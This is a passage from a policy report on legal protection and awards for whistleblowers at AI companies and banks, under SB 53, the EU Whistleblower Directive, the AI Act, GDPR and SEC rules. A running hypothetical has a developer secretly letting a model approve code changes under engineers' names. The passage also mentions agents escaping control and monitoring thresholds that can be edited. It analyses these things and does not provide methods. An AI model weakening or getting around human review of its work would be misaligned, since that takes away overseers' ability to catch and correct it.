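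Under SB 53, covered employees can report a violation of the law before it harms anyone. The San Francisco Public Press wrongly wrote that they get protection only after injury or death, unless they predict a catastrophe. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident do require that harm has already happened, but that definition determines which employees are covered, not what they may report. Contrary to what one advocate told the newspaper, employees also don't have to prove that a catastrophe will happen, because the test is reasonable cause to believe.

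The catastrophic-risk threshold is still very high. A danger that might kill 50 people falls just short of it. LawAI adds that a model threatening hundreds of lives through separate incidents might not qualify either.

In *AI Whistleblowing Law*, Ganz and Koch (2026) worry that people who work with AI companies as volunteers can fall outside whistleblower laws, even though they are well placed to notice safety problems. This is a serious gap for model testing, which outsiders often do. It matters less for the secret removal of oversight because, unlike a contractor who maintains a company's approval software, an unpaid tester would rarely see it.

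### New York, Illinois and Congress

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, relies on the state's existing whistleblower law. The San Francisco Public Press reports that this law protects employees who reasonably believe they are reporting "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". LawAI notes that it also covers contractors, and that a threat of significant harm to one person can be enough. Since January 2025, Illinois's general Whistleblower Act has also protected good-faith reports of substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. An engineer in either state wouldn't have to foresee more than 50 casualties, but she would still have to explain why approval by a capable model was dangerous.

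Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S. 1792) in May 2025 (U.S. Congress, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025). The bill would use the same "substantial and specific danger" standard across the country. Whistleblowers would first complain to the Department of Labor and could take the case to a federal jury after 180 days, according to the National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. Grassley's announcement on Capitol Releases lists reinstatement, back pay and compensation among the remedies. The bill would also void agreements that force whistleblowers into arbitration.

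| Law or bill | Who may report | What they may report | A broken framework promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Covered employees | Danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | Covered at a large developer |
| Section 1102.5 | All employees | Any violation of law | Covered at a large developer |
| New York's general law | Employees and contractors | A violation of law, or a substantial and specific danger | Covered if illegal or dangerous |
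| S. 1792 (not yet law) | Current and former employees; contractors too in the defence-bill version | A substantial and specific danger, or some violations of law | Unclear unless dangerous |

Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) warn in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that S. 1792 could leave employees who report violations of state AI law unprotected. In the example, the developer has broken a promise that California law makes binding, so the federal bill might help the engineer only if she could show that the unreviewed changes were dangerous, which is the hardest part of her case.

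Sayidali and colleagues identify other gaps in the federal bill. It would make agreements that silence whistleblowers unenforceable but wouldn't punish a company for imposing them, which financial regulators can do. SB 53 goes further by forbidding a frontier developer to enter into a contract that stops a covered employee from making a protected report. It is also unclear whether the federal bill would stop a company from taking back a whistleblower's shares, which at an AI company may be worth more than several years' salary.

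S. 1792 itself is still in committee, according to PolicySoup's tracking page, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections, including for contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. By mid-October, the House had passed its version of the defence bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another, according to Cooper and Burke (2026), *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. Both chambers would have to agree to the amendment before it could take effect.

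The Great American AI Act, a separate proposal, could weaken the protection that Californians already have. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published it in June 2026 as a 269-page discussion draft (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework*, 2026). It contains whistleblower protections, but it would also override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In July Obernolte introduced a narrower bill drawn from it, the FRONTIER Act, which would set national rules for transparency, independent audits and incident reporting. In late August one representative was still pressing for a committee to take up that bill in September (Kelley, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

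In a December 2025 letter that Transparency International U.S. (2025) published, whistleblower groups objected to a federal law overriding state AI laws, partly because it would remove the safety standards whose violation employees could report. California's section 1102.5 might survive such a law but be useless to the engineer, because if Congress cancelled the duty to follow a published framework and put nothing similar in its place, the developer's broken promise would no longer be a violation of law.

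## What does European law protect?

European law protects more kinds of insider than California's does, and it makes an employer that punishes a whistleblower prove that it had a good reason. But it protects only insiders who report a breach of EU law, and secretly removing human oversight isn't always a breach. A bank whose loan officers sign off an AI system's decisions without reading them is probably already breaking data protection law, but an AI developer that secretly lets a model approve its code may not be breaking any clear rule.

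The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), usually known as the Whistleblower Directive, sets minimum standards of protection that each member country writes into its own law. Article 87 of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87*, applies the Directive to reports of breaches of the Act. The European Commission dates this protection from 2 August 2026, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act* (2025). The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a group that supports insiders at AI companies, argues in *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) that it began earlier, because the Act is a product safety law and the Directive already covered those. The dispute now matters mainly to people who reported before August 2026.

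### Who can report, and what counts as a breach

The Directive protects people who learn of a breach through their work, including employees, civil servants, self-employed contractors, the staff of subcontractors and suppliers, shareholders, board members, volunteers and trainees. It also covers former workers, job applicants, people who help a whistleblower, and colleagues or relatives who might face retaliation over the report. An engineer who maintains a developer's approval software through an outside contractor would be protected in Europe but not under California's SB 53. The retaliation that the Directive forbids includes ending a contract for services early.

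Protection under the Directive depends more on location than on job title. Koivula and Koch explain in a guide on artificialintelligenceact.eu that the Directive covers people who work in the EU or hold an EU employment contract, whatever their citizenship. An engineer who works in California on an American contract is not covered, even if her employer sells its models across Europe.

To be protected, a whistleblower needs reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true and that it concerns a breach within the Directive's scope. She doesn't need proof, and she keeps her protection if an honest and reasonable belief turns out to be wrong. This is valuable for AI insiders because lawyers are still unsure what some parts of the AI Act cover.

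The Directive's definition of a breach suits secret removal well because it includes acts that "defeat the object or the purpose" of a rule, even if they comply with its wording. Nominal approval is an obvious candidate, since the organisation supplies the human that the rule requires but gives that person no chance to act. Information about attempts to conceal a breach is also covered. But the breach must involve a rule of EU law, so breaking a company's own promise is not enough. The Directive also leaves national security to the member countries, and the AI Act excludes systems used only for military or national security purposes.

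### Where to take a report

Companies with at least 50 workers must run an internal reporting channel. They have seven days to acknowledge a report and, after that, up to three months to tell the whistleblower what they are doing about it. National authorities must run channels with similar deadlines, but in justified cases they can take up to six months to tell the whistleblower what they are doing. Countries should encourage people to try the internal channel first, but whistleblowers don't have to. The engineer at the AI developer, where two executives and a member of the compliance staff already know the secret, could therefore report directly to a national authority.

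The conditions for going public are much narrower. A whistleblower can do so if she has reported to an authority and it has not acted appropriately by its deadline. She can go public immediately if she reasonably believes that there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. The same applies if she reasonably believes that reporting to an authority would expose her to retaliation or would probably achieve nothing, for example because someone might destroy the evidence. Koivula and Koch's guide treats an ignored internal report as enough, but the Directive's text requires a report to an authority as well.

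An insider who went straight to a reporter, as people at Cigna and Meta did, would usually need one of these exceptions. The engineer has a decent argument for the last one, because four of the twelve people who know the secret maintain the approval software and could alter its records. Some countries also protect journalists' sources under separate press laws, which the Directive leaves in place.

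### If the employer retaliates

Suppose the engineer reports in March and loses a promotion in May. In court she has to prove only that she reported and that she lost the promotion. The court then presumes retaliation, and the employer must prove that it had "duly justified grounds", such as a team-wide freeze on promotions. In California she would first have to prove a link between the report and the lost promotion.

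Confidentiality agreements can't stop a protected report, as long as the whistleblower reasonably believed the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. She can disclose trade secrets under the same condition. An employer can't make her sign these rights away or force her into private arbitration. She also isn't liable for how she obtained the information, unless she committed a separate crime in getting it. Copying approval records she sees in her normal work should be safe, but breaking into an executive's email would not be.

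An insider would rely on her own country's version of the European rules, which differs between countries. Koivula and Koch cite a 2024 Commission report that found several countries' laws fall short, both in which breaches they cover and in how they protect against retaliation. Some national authorities don't accept anonymous reports, and many countries have added restrictions on going public. Belgium offers whistleblowers psychological support and help with legal costs. Ireland had not yet named an authority to receive reports about AI when Koivula and Koch wrote their guide, before August 2026.

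They also warned that some countries might be slow to add the AI Act to their whistleblower laws. Article 87 is part of a regulation, which binds without national legislation. A whistleblower in one of those countries could therefore argue that the courts must protect her anyway, though she might be the first to test that argument.

### The AI Office's reporting tool

The AI Office opened its own whistleblower channel on 24 November 2025. The Office is the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act against providers of general-purpose models. AIWI, which advised on the channel's policies, calls it the first in the world to specialise in AI. According to Latvijas Banka's *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act*, the channel takes reports about providers of general-purpose models and about AI systems that the Office supervises directly. These systems are mainly those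 that a company builds on its own model and those inside the largest online platforms and search engines.

The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* lets insiders report anonymously in any official EU language, attach documents, and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox without giving a name. According to AIWI, three staff members receive the reports and need the whistleblower's consent before giving third parties any information that identifies her. People outside the EU can also use the tool, but they get only confidentiality, not the Directive's protection against retaliation.

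According to *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026), the AI Office confirms receipt within seven working days and tells the whistleblower within fourteen whether it can handle the case. It promises feedback on what it has done within three months, or six in exceptional circumstances. That is quick for a regulator, but at 700 changes a week, the AI developer's reviewing model could approve about 9,000 more before a three-month deadline.

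An insider has to choose the right form, because the AI Office also takes ordinary complaints about AI systems and complaints from companies that build products on someone else's model. According to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*, both require the complainant's name, and a company accused through the second route can get access to the file.

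The Commission does not appear to have published how many people have used the whistleblower tool or what followed, but it has started to enforce the Act. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It is unclear whether insiders' reports played any part in this.

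### Oversight duties that do not apply yet

The AI Act's main rules on human oversight cover only high-risk systems. Article 14 binds the company that provides such a system. Article 26 binds the organisation that uses it, which must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Nominal approval would more often breach Article 26 than Article 14, because the software may have a working override button that staff don't have time to use.

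Partial removal of oversight is harder to fit under either article, since neither generally requires a person to examine every decision. An organisation that skipped review for one case in ten could still have competent overseers. A whistleblower would have to show that the organisation had ignored the provider's instructions or defeated the purpose of the rule.

Neither duty applies yet. In July 2026 the European Union postponed both, because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems with listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, an employee who reports poor oversight of one of these systems can't rely on a current breach of Article 14 or 26. The Directive does cover breaches that are "very likely to occur", which might help someone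 who warns in autumn 2027 that her employer has no plan to comply.

Many systems will remain exempt even after those dates, because the duties won't apply to a system already in use before the deadline unless its design changes significantly. The exemption covers every later copy of the same type and model, so a bank could install a credit-scoring system in 2029 and have no Article 26 duties if the provider had first sold that model in 2026. Systems intended for public authorities are exempt only until August 2030.

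### A bank that signs without looking

Suppose a bank tells customers that a loan officer decides every application. Ten officers together handle 600 applications a day, and an AI system scores each application. The officers study the 60 applications closest to the cut-off. They click through the other 540 in a few seconds each and always follow the score. They refuse about 200 of those 540.

AI systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, as Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* notes, but the bank has no duty under Article 26 of the AI Act before December 2027. A loan officer who wanted to report the removal of human oversight today would do better to rely on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The Whistleblower Directive has covered GDPR breaches from the start.

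Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Under guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018, the bank could not avoid this rule merely by having an officer sign every decision. Human involvement must be more than a token gesture, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

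The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, took a similarly practical view in December 2023. It ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. In that case, a lender had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency, supplied a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated the score and the lender made the decision. But the German court that referred the case had found that lenders almost always refused a loan when the score was poor.

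If an outside agency supplies the bank's scores, the judgment applies almost directly. If the bank calculates them itself, the guidelines matter more, but the reasoning is much the same. The court did not say how strongly the bank must rely on the scores. Five hundred and forty applications a day with no departures from the score would be very good evidence of strong reliance, especially alongside records of how long each approval took.

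Article 22 gives the right to each applicant, so the bank can't justify refusing 200 people automatically by pointing to the 60 applications an officer reviewed carefully. This makes the GDPR unusually useful against partial removal of human oversight. If the law only required review in general terms, the bank could argue about whether it had done enough overall.

The bank has a better defence in Article 22's exceptions, which allow automated decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. A bank relying on the contract or on consent must let applicants obtain human intervention and contest the result. The GDPR also requires it to tell them about the automated decision-making, but this bank told them that a loan officer decides. An honest bank might be able to automate the same decisions lawfully, so much of the wrongdoing lies in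 the secrecy. A 2023 consumer credit directive, which countries were due to apply from 20 November 2026, adds a right to human intervention whenever a credit assessment involves automated processing, even if a person also takes part.

The officer should take her report to her country's data protection authority or its general whistleblowing channel. The AI Office is the wrong place, because the bank doesn't provide a general-purpose model and national authorities supervise banks' AI systems. If she picks the wrong national authority, it must pass her report to the right one.

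She signs about 54 unexamined decisions a day. The Directive protects her from punishment for reporting, but not necessarily for approving applications carelessly. The bank could claim that it dismissed her for failing to review applications. It would then have to explain why it dismissed only the officer who reported, when all ten worked the same way on its instructions. The risk is still real enough that she should get legal advice before reporting.

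### An AI developer with no duty to keep its promise

Suppose the AI developer that secretly removed human oversight sells its models in Europe and employs one of its approval-software engineers in Dublin. The Directive protects her, but she has to identify a breach of EU law to report. Article 14 of the AI Act is unlikely to help, even once it applies, because writing and approving a company's own code is not among the high-risk uses. The Act also contains no general duty to keep published safety promises, unlike SB 53, which imposes one on large developers.

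Her report would have to be based on the duties of model providers. According to PPC Land, providers of the most advanced models, those with "systemic risk", must evaluate them, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The Act presumes systemic risk when training a model took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold, so the Act covers more developers. The engineer could argue that human review was how the developer kept its agents from escaping control, and that the developer stopped mitigating that risk when it secretly gave 70% of the reviews to a model.

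The developer has two good replies. First, the duty is to mitigate risk, and a model that catches more bugs than hurried engineers may do that better. Second, the Act does not apply to research and development on a model before its release, according to the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which could exclude changes to training code for future models. The engineer could answer that the duty to mitigate systemic risk expressly includes risks from a model's development. Koivula and Koch consider it unclear whether whistleblower protection covers risks that arise only from a company's internal use of AI. She would be wise to focus on the monitoring code, particularly if it is used to monitor agents that run on a model already on sale.

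Her case is stronger if the developer has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Signatories write a framework for managing systemic risks, including loss of control, and share it with the AI Office. If that framework lists review by a named engineer as a safeguard, she can report that the safeguard isn't operating for 700 changes a week. The code is voluntary, and the 2026 amendments describe such codes as having "limited legal effect", so breaking it does not automatically breach the Act. But a developer that uses the code to show compliance with the Act must follow it.

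She would have something much clearer to report if the developer lied to the AI Office. If the developer told the office, in response to a request for information, that engineers review every change, the Commission could fine the developer for supplying incorrect information, regardless of what the Act requires about code review. The AI Office could ask for the approval records, but these show an engineer's name on all 1,000 of the week's changes. The office would need someone like her to explain that 700 of the names are false.

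The AI Office can't necessarily send inspectors. Since July 2026 it has had the power to enter premises in the EU, copy records and question staff, but only when supervising AI *systems*. Its powers over providers of *models* are mainly to demand information and evaluate the model. An evaluation might show that the model is dangerous, but not who approved a recent code change.

Consumer law offers a weaker alternative. The Whistleblower Directive also covers the EU's ban on misleading commercial practices, so the engineer could report the promise if the developer used it to sell subscriptions. She would have to show that it was likely to influence an average customer's decision to buy. That may be plausible if the developer's business is built on its reputation for safety, but few people choose a chatbot because of how its maker reviews training code.

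The code of practice also lists, as signs of a healthy risk culture, telling workers about the company's whistleblower policy every year and not retaliating against workers who give authorities information about systemic risks that they reasonably believe to be true. Workers cannot enforce these examples of good practice in court. For the Dublin engineer, the practices add little to the Directive. A colleague in California could use the AI Office's tool and cite her employer's signature on the code, but if the company fired her, she would have to rely on American law.

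## What do financial whistleblower programmes show?

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, receives thousands of tips about wrongdoing each year. It pays some whistleblowers millions of dollars and fines companies that try to silence them. Neither California's SB 53 nor Europe's Whistleblower Directive offers awards. Copying the SEC's awards for AI whistleblowers might achieve little, because each award is a share of a fine, and a company that breaks an oversight promise may face a small fine or none.

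### From protection to payment

Sayidali and colleagues trace the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 to the collapse of the energy company Enron and its "corporate code of silence", and the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 to the 2008 financial crisis.

Sarbanes-Oxley protects employees of publicly traded companies and of their contractors who report suspected fraud against shareholders or a breach of SEC rules. They can report to a supervisor, a federal agency or a member of Congress. An employee who suffers retaliation must first complain to the Department of Labor, and can go to court if the department has not decided within 180 days.

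In *Murray v. UBS* (2024), the Supreme Court made retaliation cases easier for whistleblowers to win. Trevor Murray was a research strategist at the bank UBS, and SEC rules required him to certify that his reports reflected his own views. He told his supervisor that the bank's traders were pressing him to skew them, and UBS fired him soon afterwards. The court ruled unanimously for Murray, holding that whistleblowers must prove that their whistleblowing contributed to the punishment, but not that the employer meant to retaliate. In 2025, however, thirteen years after he lost his job, an appeals court ordered a new trial because of how the trial judge had explained "contributed" to the jury. An engineer whose name appears on reviews she never did is in a similar position to Murray, because her signature is also supposed to guarantee independent judgment.

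Dodd-Frank added double back pay for whistleblowers who suffer retaliation and let them go straight to court. Paul Somers, a vice president at Digital Realty, sued under the Act after he complained to senior management and was fired. In *Digital Realty v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court unanimously ruled against him because he had never reported his concerns to the SEC. An employee who wants Dodd-Frank's protection therefore has to report to the SEC before the company retaliates, even if she would rather let her managers try to fix the problem first.

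Dodd-Frank also created the award programme, which works like this:

1. The insider voluntarily gives the SEC original information, before investigators ask her about it. She can stay anonymous if a lawyer submits the tip for her, though she must identify herself to the SEC before it pays her.
2. If the information leads to a successful case with sanctions of more than $1 million, the SEC posts a notice. She then has 90 days to claim an award, according to the SEC's *Whistleblower Actions During Government Shutdown*.
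3. The SEC awards 10–30% of the money it collects. It pays more for important information and sustained help, and less to people who waited too long or took part in the wrongdoing.
4. The money comes from a fund that the SEC fills with penalties from lawbreakers, so harmed investors don't pay for the award.

Taking part in the wrongdoing doesn't necessarily rule out an award. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) records four awards that the SEC reduced because the whistleblower had taken part in the wrongdoing or profited from it. This is relevant to the secret removal of oversight because the people who know most about it usually helped to carry it out. All twelve people who know the AI developer's secret had some part in it. The SEC is stricter with compliance staff, who generally have to wait 120 days after alerting the company before they can earn an award.

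The SEC also denies awards to people who never gave it their information. The insiders at Cigna, NaviHealth and Meta who spoke only to reporters would have received no award, even if they had exposed securities fraud.

A company breaks the SEC's Rule 21F-17 by imposing an agreement that discourages people from reporting, even if nobody stays silent as a result. This matters because employees often don't know that a gagging clause is unenforceable, so it can deter them anyway, as Sayidali and colleagues explain. According to Outten & Golden (2025), the SEC brought 11 cases against companies that had impeded whistleblowers in fiscal 2024, and the largest penalty was $18 million, against J.P. Morgan Securities. Its agreements had restricted clients, not employees. The previous record for a stand-alone case was $10 million, according to a letter from the SEC to Senator Grassley. The rule can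 matter to AI companies too, since whistleblowers have complained to the SEC about OpenAI's confidentiality agreements, as Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* notes.

### Many tips, few awards

The SEC made 65 whistleblower awards worth more than $158 million in fiscal 2026, which ended on 30 September (Smoak, 2026, *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*). The total was well above the previous year's but far below the roughly $600 million of fiscal 2023, when one person received $279 million. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives and runs a similar programme, paid over $193 million in 2026 (Phillips & Cohen, 2026).

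Tips to the SEC rose from 12,322 in fiscal 2022 to 24,980 in 2024 (Arnold & Porter, 2024) and about 27,000 in 2025. But two people sent many of them, including about 12,000 in 2025, or some sixteen a day each. Carlton Fields' *Is SEC Whistleblower Program Topping Out?* reports that without the two heaviest senders, the number of tips did not grow between 2023 and 2024. In 2025, tips from everyone else rose by about a third.

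| Fiscal year | Tips | Tips without the two heaviest senders | People who received awards | Money awarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 18,354 | About 11,000 | 68 | About $600 million |
| 2024 | About 24,980 | About 11,000 | 47 | Over $255 million |
| 2025 | About 27,000 | About 15,000 | 48 | Over $60 million |

In fiscal 2024, the SEC gave an award to one person for every 530 tips it received, or one for every 230 or so excluding tips from the two people who sent the most. This ratio doesn't measure how many tips were useful. Most of the 47 people who received awards had sent their tips years earlier, because the SEC has to investigate, win the case, collect the money and then judge the claims. A good tip also earns nothing if the sanctions total $1 million or less, or if the company can't pay. In one 2025 case, a whistleblower explained complicated transactions and identified key witnesses,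 but received no money because the SEC had collected none.

The SEC's capacity also limits how many tips lead to action. It filed 348 enforcement actions in fiscal 2026 (SEC, 2026). Even if each had begun with a different tip, about 98% of a year's 15,000 tips would have led to no action, however good they were. Outten & Golden (2026) report that the SEC's staff shrank by 17% during fiscal 2025.

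A better measure of quality is the share of tips worth investigating. The Justice Department's Criminal Division, which runs a newer and smaller programme, judged that almost 40% of more than 300 tips merited further investigation, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Whistleblowing in Focus*. Meriting investigation is a much lower standard than winning a case, and the division handles different crimes, so the SEC's figure could be quite different. But the division's figure shows that a programme can get many useful leads and still pay very few people.

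For someone deciding whether to report, the success rate of claims may be more relevant. In fiscal 2025 the SEC gave awards to 48 people and refused 275, so roughly one in seven succeeded. *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size* (Wang, 2026) reports that three people received nearly 90% of the $88 million the SEC had awarded by August 2026, while 14 others received less than $500,000 each. An engineer at a leading AI company could lose more than that in salary and shares within a year.

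### Two Sigma's unguarded settings

The SEC's case against Two Sigma, a New York hedge fund firm that manages more than $60 billion and trades with computer models, is unusually similar to the removal of oversight at an AI developer. Two Sigma kept the code for its live trading system in a secure file that only its engineering team could update, according to Global Trading's *Two Sigma fined US$90m by SEC over trading model scandal*. But the settings for some live models were in a separate database, which staff could change without anyone's approval. Changing a setting can alter what a model buys and sells, just as changing its code can.

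Employees had recognised the weakness by March 2019, but Two Sigma took more than four years to deal with it. In the meantime, one employee made unauthorised changes to the models. The SEC also charged the firm with failing to supervise him (Morrison Foerster, 2025), and federal prosecutors later charged a former researcher with fraud over the changes. Two Sigma repaid $165 million to the affected funds and accounts and agreed to pay $90 million in penalties (SEC, 2025). It neither admitted nor denied the findings (Bloomberg Law, *Two Sigma Waited Four Years to Fix Known Flaw, SEC Alleges*, 2025).

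An AI developer could leave the same gap. Its engineers might review every line of monitoring code while anyone on the team could change the threshold at which the code raises an alarm. An auditor who checked only the code reviews would find nothing wrong.

Two Sigma also made departing employees state that they had not filed a complaint with any government agency. InvestmentNews' *NYC advisors ignored vulnerabilities in models for four years, fined $90M* (2025) explains that this could identify whistleblowers and deter people who feared losing payments due after they left. Someone who had secretly tipped off the SEC would have had to lie, or refuse to sign and probably reveal herself. The clause did not forbid reporting, which may be why it seemed harmless to its drafters.

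Staff at Two Sigma knew about the weakness for years while the SEC was offering awards for this kind of information. A whistleblower whose tip led to the case could have earned between $9 million and $27 million from the penalties. Either nobody reported the weakness early on, or somebody did and the SEC took years to act. It is unclear which, because the SEC protects informants' identities.

The penalties were large partly because an investment adviser owes its clients a fiduciary duty to look after their interests, whether or not it has promised any particular safeguard. An AI developer generally owes its customers no such duty, so if it never promised to review changes to settings, an insider might have no violation to report.

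### A chief executive who wanted a name

Confidentiality protects whistleblowers only if executives respect it. In 2016 the British bank Barclays received anonymous letters criticising a recently hired senior employee. Jes Staley, the chief executive, thought the letters were an unfair personal attack and asked the bank's security team to find out who had written them. Colleagues told him to stop. He later tried again, apparently mistakenly believing that he now had permission, and the security team got help from an American law enforcement agency but never identified the author.

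British regulators fined Staley £642,430 in 2018, and Barclays cut his bonus by £500,000. New York's financial regulator fined the bank another $15 million. But the British regulators did not find that Staley lacked integrity, and he kept his job until 2021, when he left over a different matter. The case shows that regulators will punish a chief executive personally for trying to identify a whistleblower, but that the executive may still keep his job.

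If a report described how the approval software enters the false names, executives at the AI developer could narrow its source to the four engineers who maintain the software, without help from a security team. One of those engineers would be safer reporting only that the names are false, which any reviewing engineer could have noticed, and saving the technical details for the authorities.

### Does money bring better reports?

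Givati's *A Theory of Whistleblower Rewards* (2016) treats the size of an award as a trade-off. A larger award persuades more employees to report despite the personal consequences, which discourages employers from breaking the law, but it also makes false accusations more tempting.

An award may have to be several times what a whistleblower expects to lose, because she might not receive one. Suppose an engineer expects to lose $2 million in pay and shares if she reports, and thinks she has a one-in-four chance of an award. The award would have to be $8 million for her to expect to break even. If the authorities pay 20% of the fine, the fine would have to be $40 million.

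Few whistleblowers seem to act only for money. Beri and Baker found that money was a motive in 27% of their 30 cases, while at least 87% of the whistleblowers appeared to have moral reasons. Awards were rarely available in those cases, so the figure for money may be low. But in another study they cite, drug-industry whistleblowers who stood to receive 15–25% of the money recovered still named integrity, justice and altruism as their main motives.

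Offering money could weaken such motives. In *The Incentives Matrix*, Feldman and Lobel (2010) asked more than 2,000 American employees how they would respond to misconduct at work. They concluded that awards can be unnecessary or even counterproductive when people already see the misconduct as seriously wrong. In a laboratory experiment for *Motivating Whistleblowers*, Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2020) let participants report a manager's lawbreaking at a cost to themselves. Awards made participants considerably more likely to report, without much weakening their other motives. Although the participants didn't risk their careers, the experiment is probably the better guide, because people describing what they would do have good reason to play down money.

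Evidence from real cases also supports awards. *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) studied lawsuits in which whistleblowers sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of what it recovers. Where court rulings had strengthened the incentives, whistleblowers filed more lawsuits, and the government joined a larger share of them. That share should have fallen if the money had mainly attracted bad claims. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) likewise found that employees exposed a larger share of frauds in health care, where such awards are common, than in other industries.

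Protection alone can encourage false reports. In the laboratory experiment in *Whistleblower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2020), easily obtained protection led to more reports, both true and false. The false reports made prosecutors less willing to investigate, which weakened deterrence. The effect was smaller when protection depended on facts instead of the whistleblower's belief. SB 53 and the European Directive both base protection on the whistleblower's belief, but require that belief to be reasonable.

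The SEC pays only when a tip leads to a successful case, so a lie is unlikely to earn anything. Useless reports are a more obvious burden than false ones. In fiscal 2025 the SEC barred five people from the programme over frivolous award claims. Two people sending sixteen tips a day could overwhelm an AI regulator with a small staff.

### What would the engineer be paid?

Beri and Baker recommend that AI whistleblowers receive 10–30% of any sanction, as in the SEC's programme. Suppose California added such awards to SB 53, including the rule that sanctions must exceed $1 million. An engineer then reports that the AI developer lets a model approve 700 changes a week under engineers' names. Her award would depend mostly on the legal label for what the developer did:

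| What the authorities prove | Fine | Award at 10–30% |
|---|---|---|
| The developer ignored an internal policy | None | None |
| It broke its published framework, and the court counts one violation | At most $1 million | None, because the fine does not exceed $1 million |
| It broke its framework, and the court counts each of one week's 700 approvals | At most $700 million | At most $70–210 million |
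| It deceived investors, and the SEC wins an assumed $40 million | $40 million | $4–12 million |

The same facts could earn her nothing or a very large award. Removing the $1 million threshold would help only a little, because a single violation would then earn her at most $300,000, far below the $8 million she needs to break even.

Partial removal of oversight makes the problem worse. If the model approved only ten changes a week under false names, the maximum weekly fine would be $10 million, even if the court counted each approval as a separate violation, and the award would be at most $3 million. Outsiders would find ten false approvals much harder to detect than 700, so the insider's information would be more valuable even though her award would be smaller.

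For now, securities law offers the best chance of an award. The National Whistleblower Center notes that the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would not provide awards, but that AI employees can use Dodd-Frank when a company breaks securities law, for example in how it markets its technology or seeks investors. If the developer falsely told investors that engineers review every change, the engineer could report this to the SEC. She would have to show that the false claim mattered to investors, which is easier if the developer presented careful review as a reason to trust its business.

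The SEC has already treated a false account of people's role in an AI system as a securities violation. In January 2025 it settled a case against Presto, a restaurant technology company that had said its AI product removed the need for people to take drive-through orders, when people were still helping with most of them. Presto hid human work, whereas a company that secretly removed human oversight would be hiding automation, but the deception is otherwise similar. The SEC imposed no fine on Presto, so a whistleblower would have received no award, because awards are a share, up to 30%, of the money collected.

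European fines are large enough to fund awards. At the SEC's rates, a €15 million fine under the AI Act would yield an award of €1.5 million to €4.5 million, but the Directive doesn't require anyone to pay such awards.

A better programme for AI would guarantee a minimum award whenever an authority confirms that a company secretly removed promised oversight, regardless of the fine. A regulator could finance this with a fund like the SEC's, which held about $319 million at the end of fiscal 2025, using large fines from some cases to pay whistleblowers in others. A guaranteed minimum would make false reports somewhat more tempting, but an investigator could quickly check a claim about forged approvals by asking the named engineers whether they had reviewed the changes.

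Even a guaranteed award would need a law requiring companies to keep their oversight promises, since no authority is likely to investigate a company for breaking a promise it may lawfully ignore.

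## How often do insiders report, and what stops them at AI companies?

In surveys, between half and three quarters of employees who see misconduct at work say they report it. The rate at AI companies is unknown, because none appears to publish how many reports its staff make. The obstacles are better documented. Until 2024, people who left OpenAI and then criticised it risked losing shares worth millions of dollars. In autumn 2026, the company fired three safety researchers it accused of mishandling sensitive information.

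### What employees say they do

The Ethics & Compliance Initiative, an American organisation, has surveyed workers about misconduct since 1994. *ECI Announces Publication of the Global Business Ethics Survey U.S. Trends Report* (2025) gives its US results for 2023, based on more than 2,800 employees. Of those employees, 46% had observed misconduct. Among those who observed it, 64% reported it, down from 75% in 2017, and 49% of those who reported it perceived retaliation. In a group of 100 employees, that means about 46 observed misconduct, of whom 17 did not report it and 29 did, and 14 of those 29 perceived retaliation.

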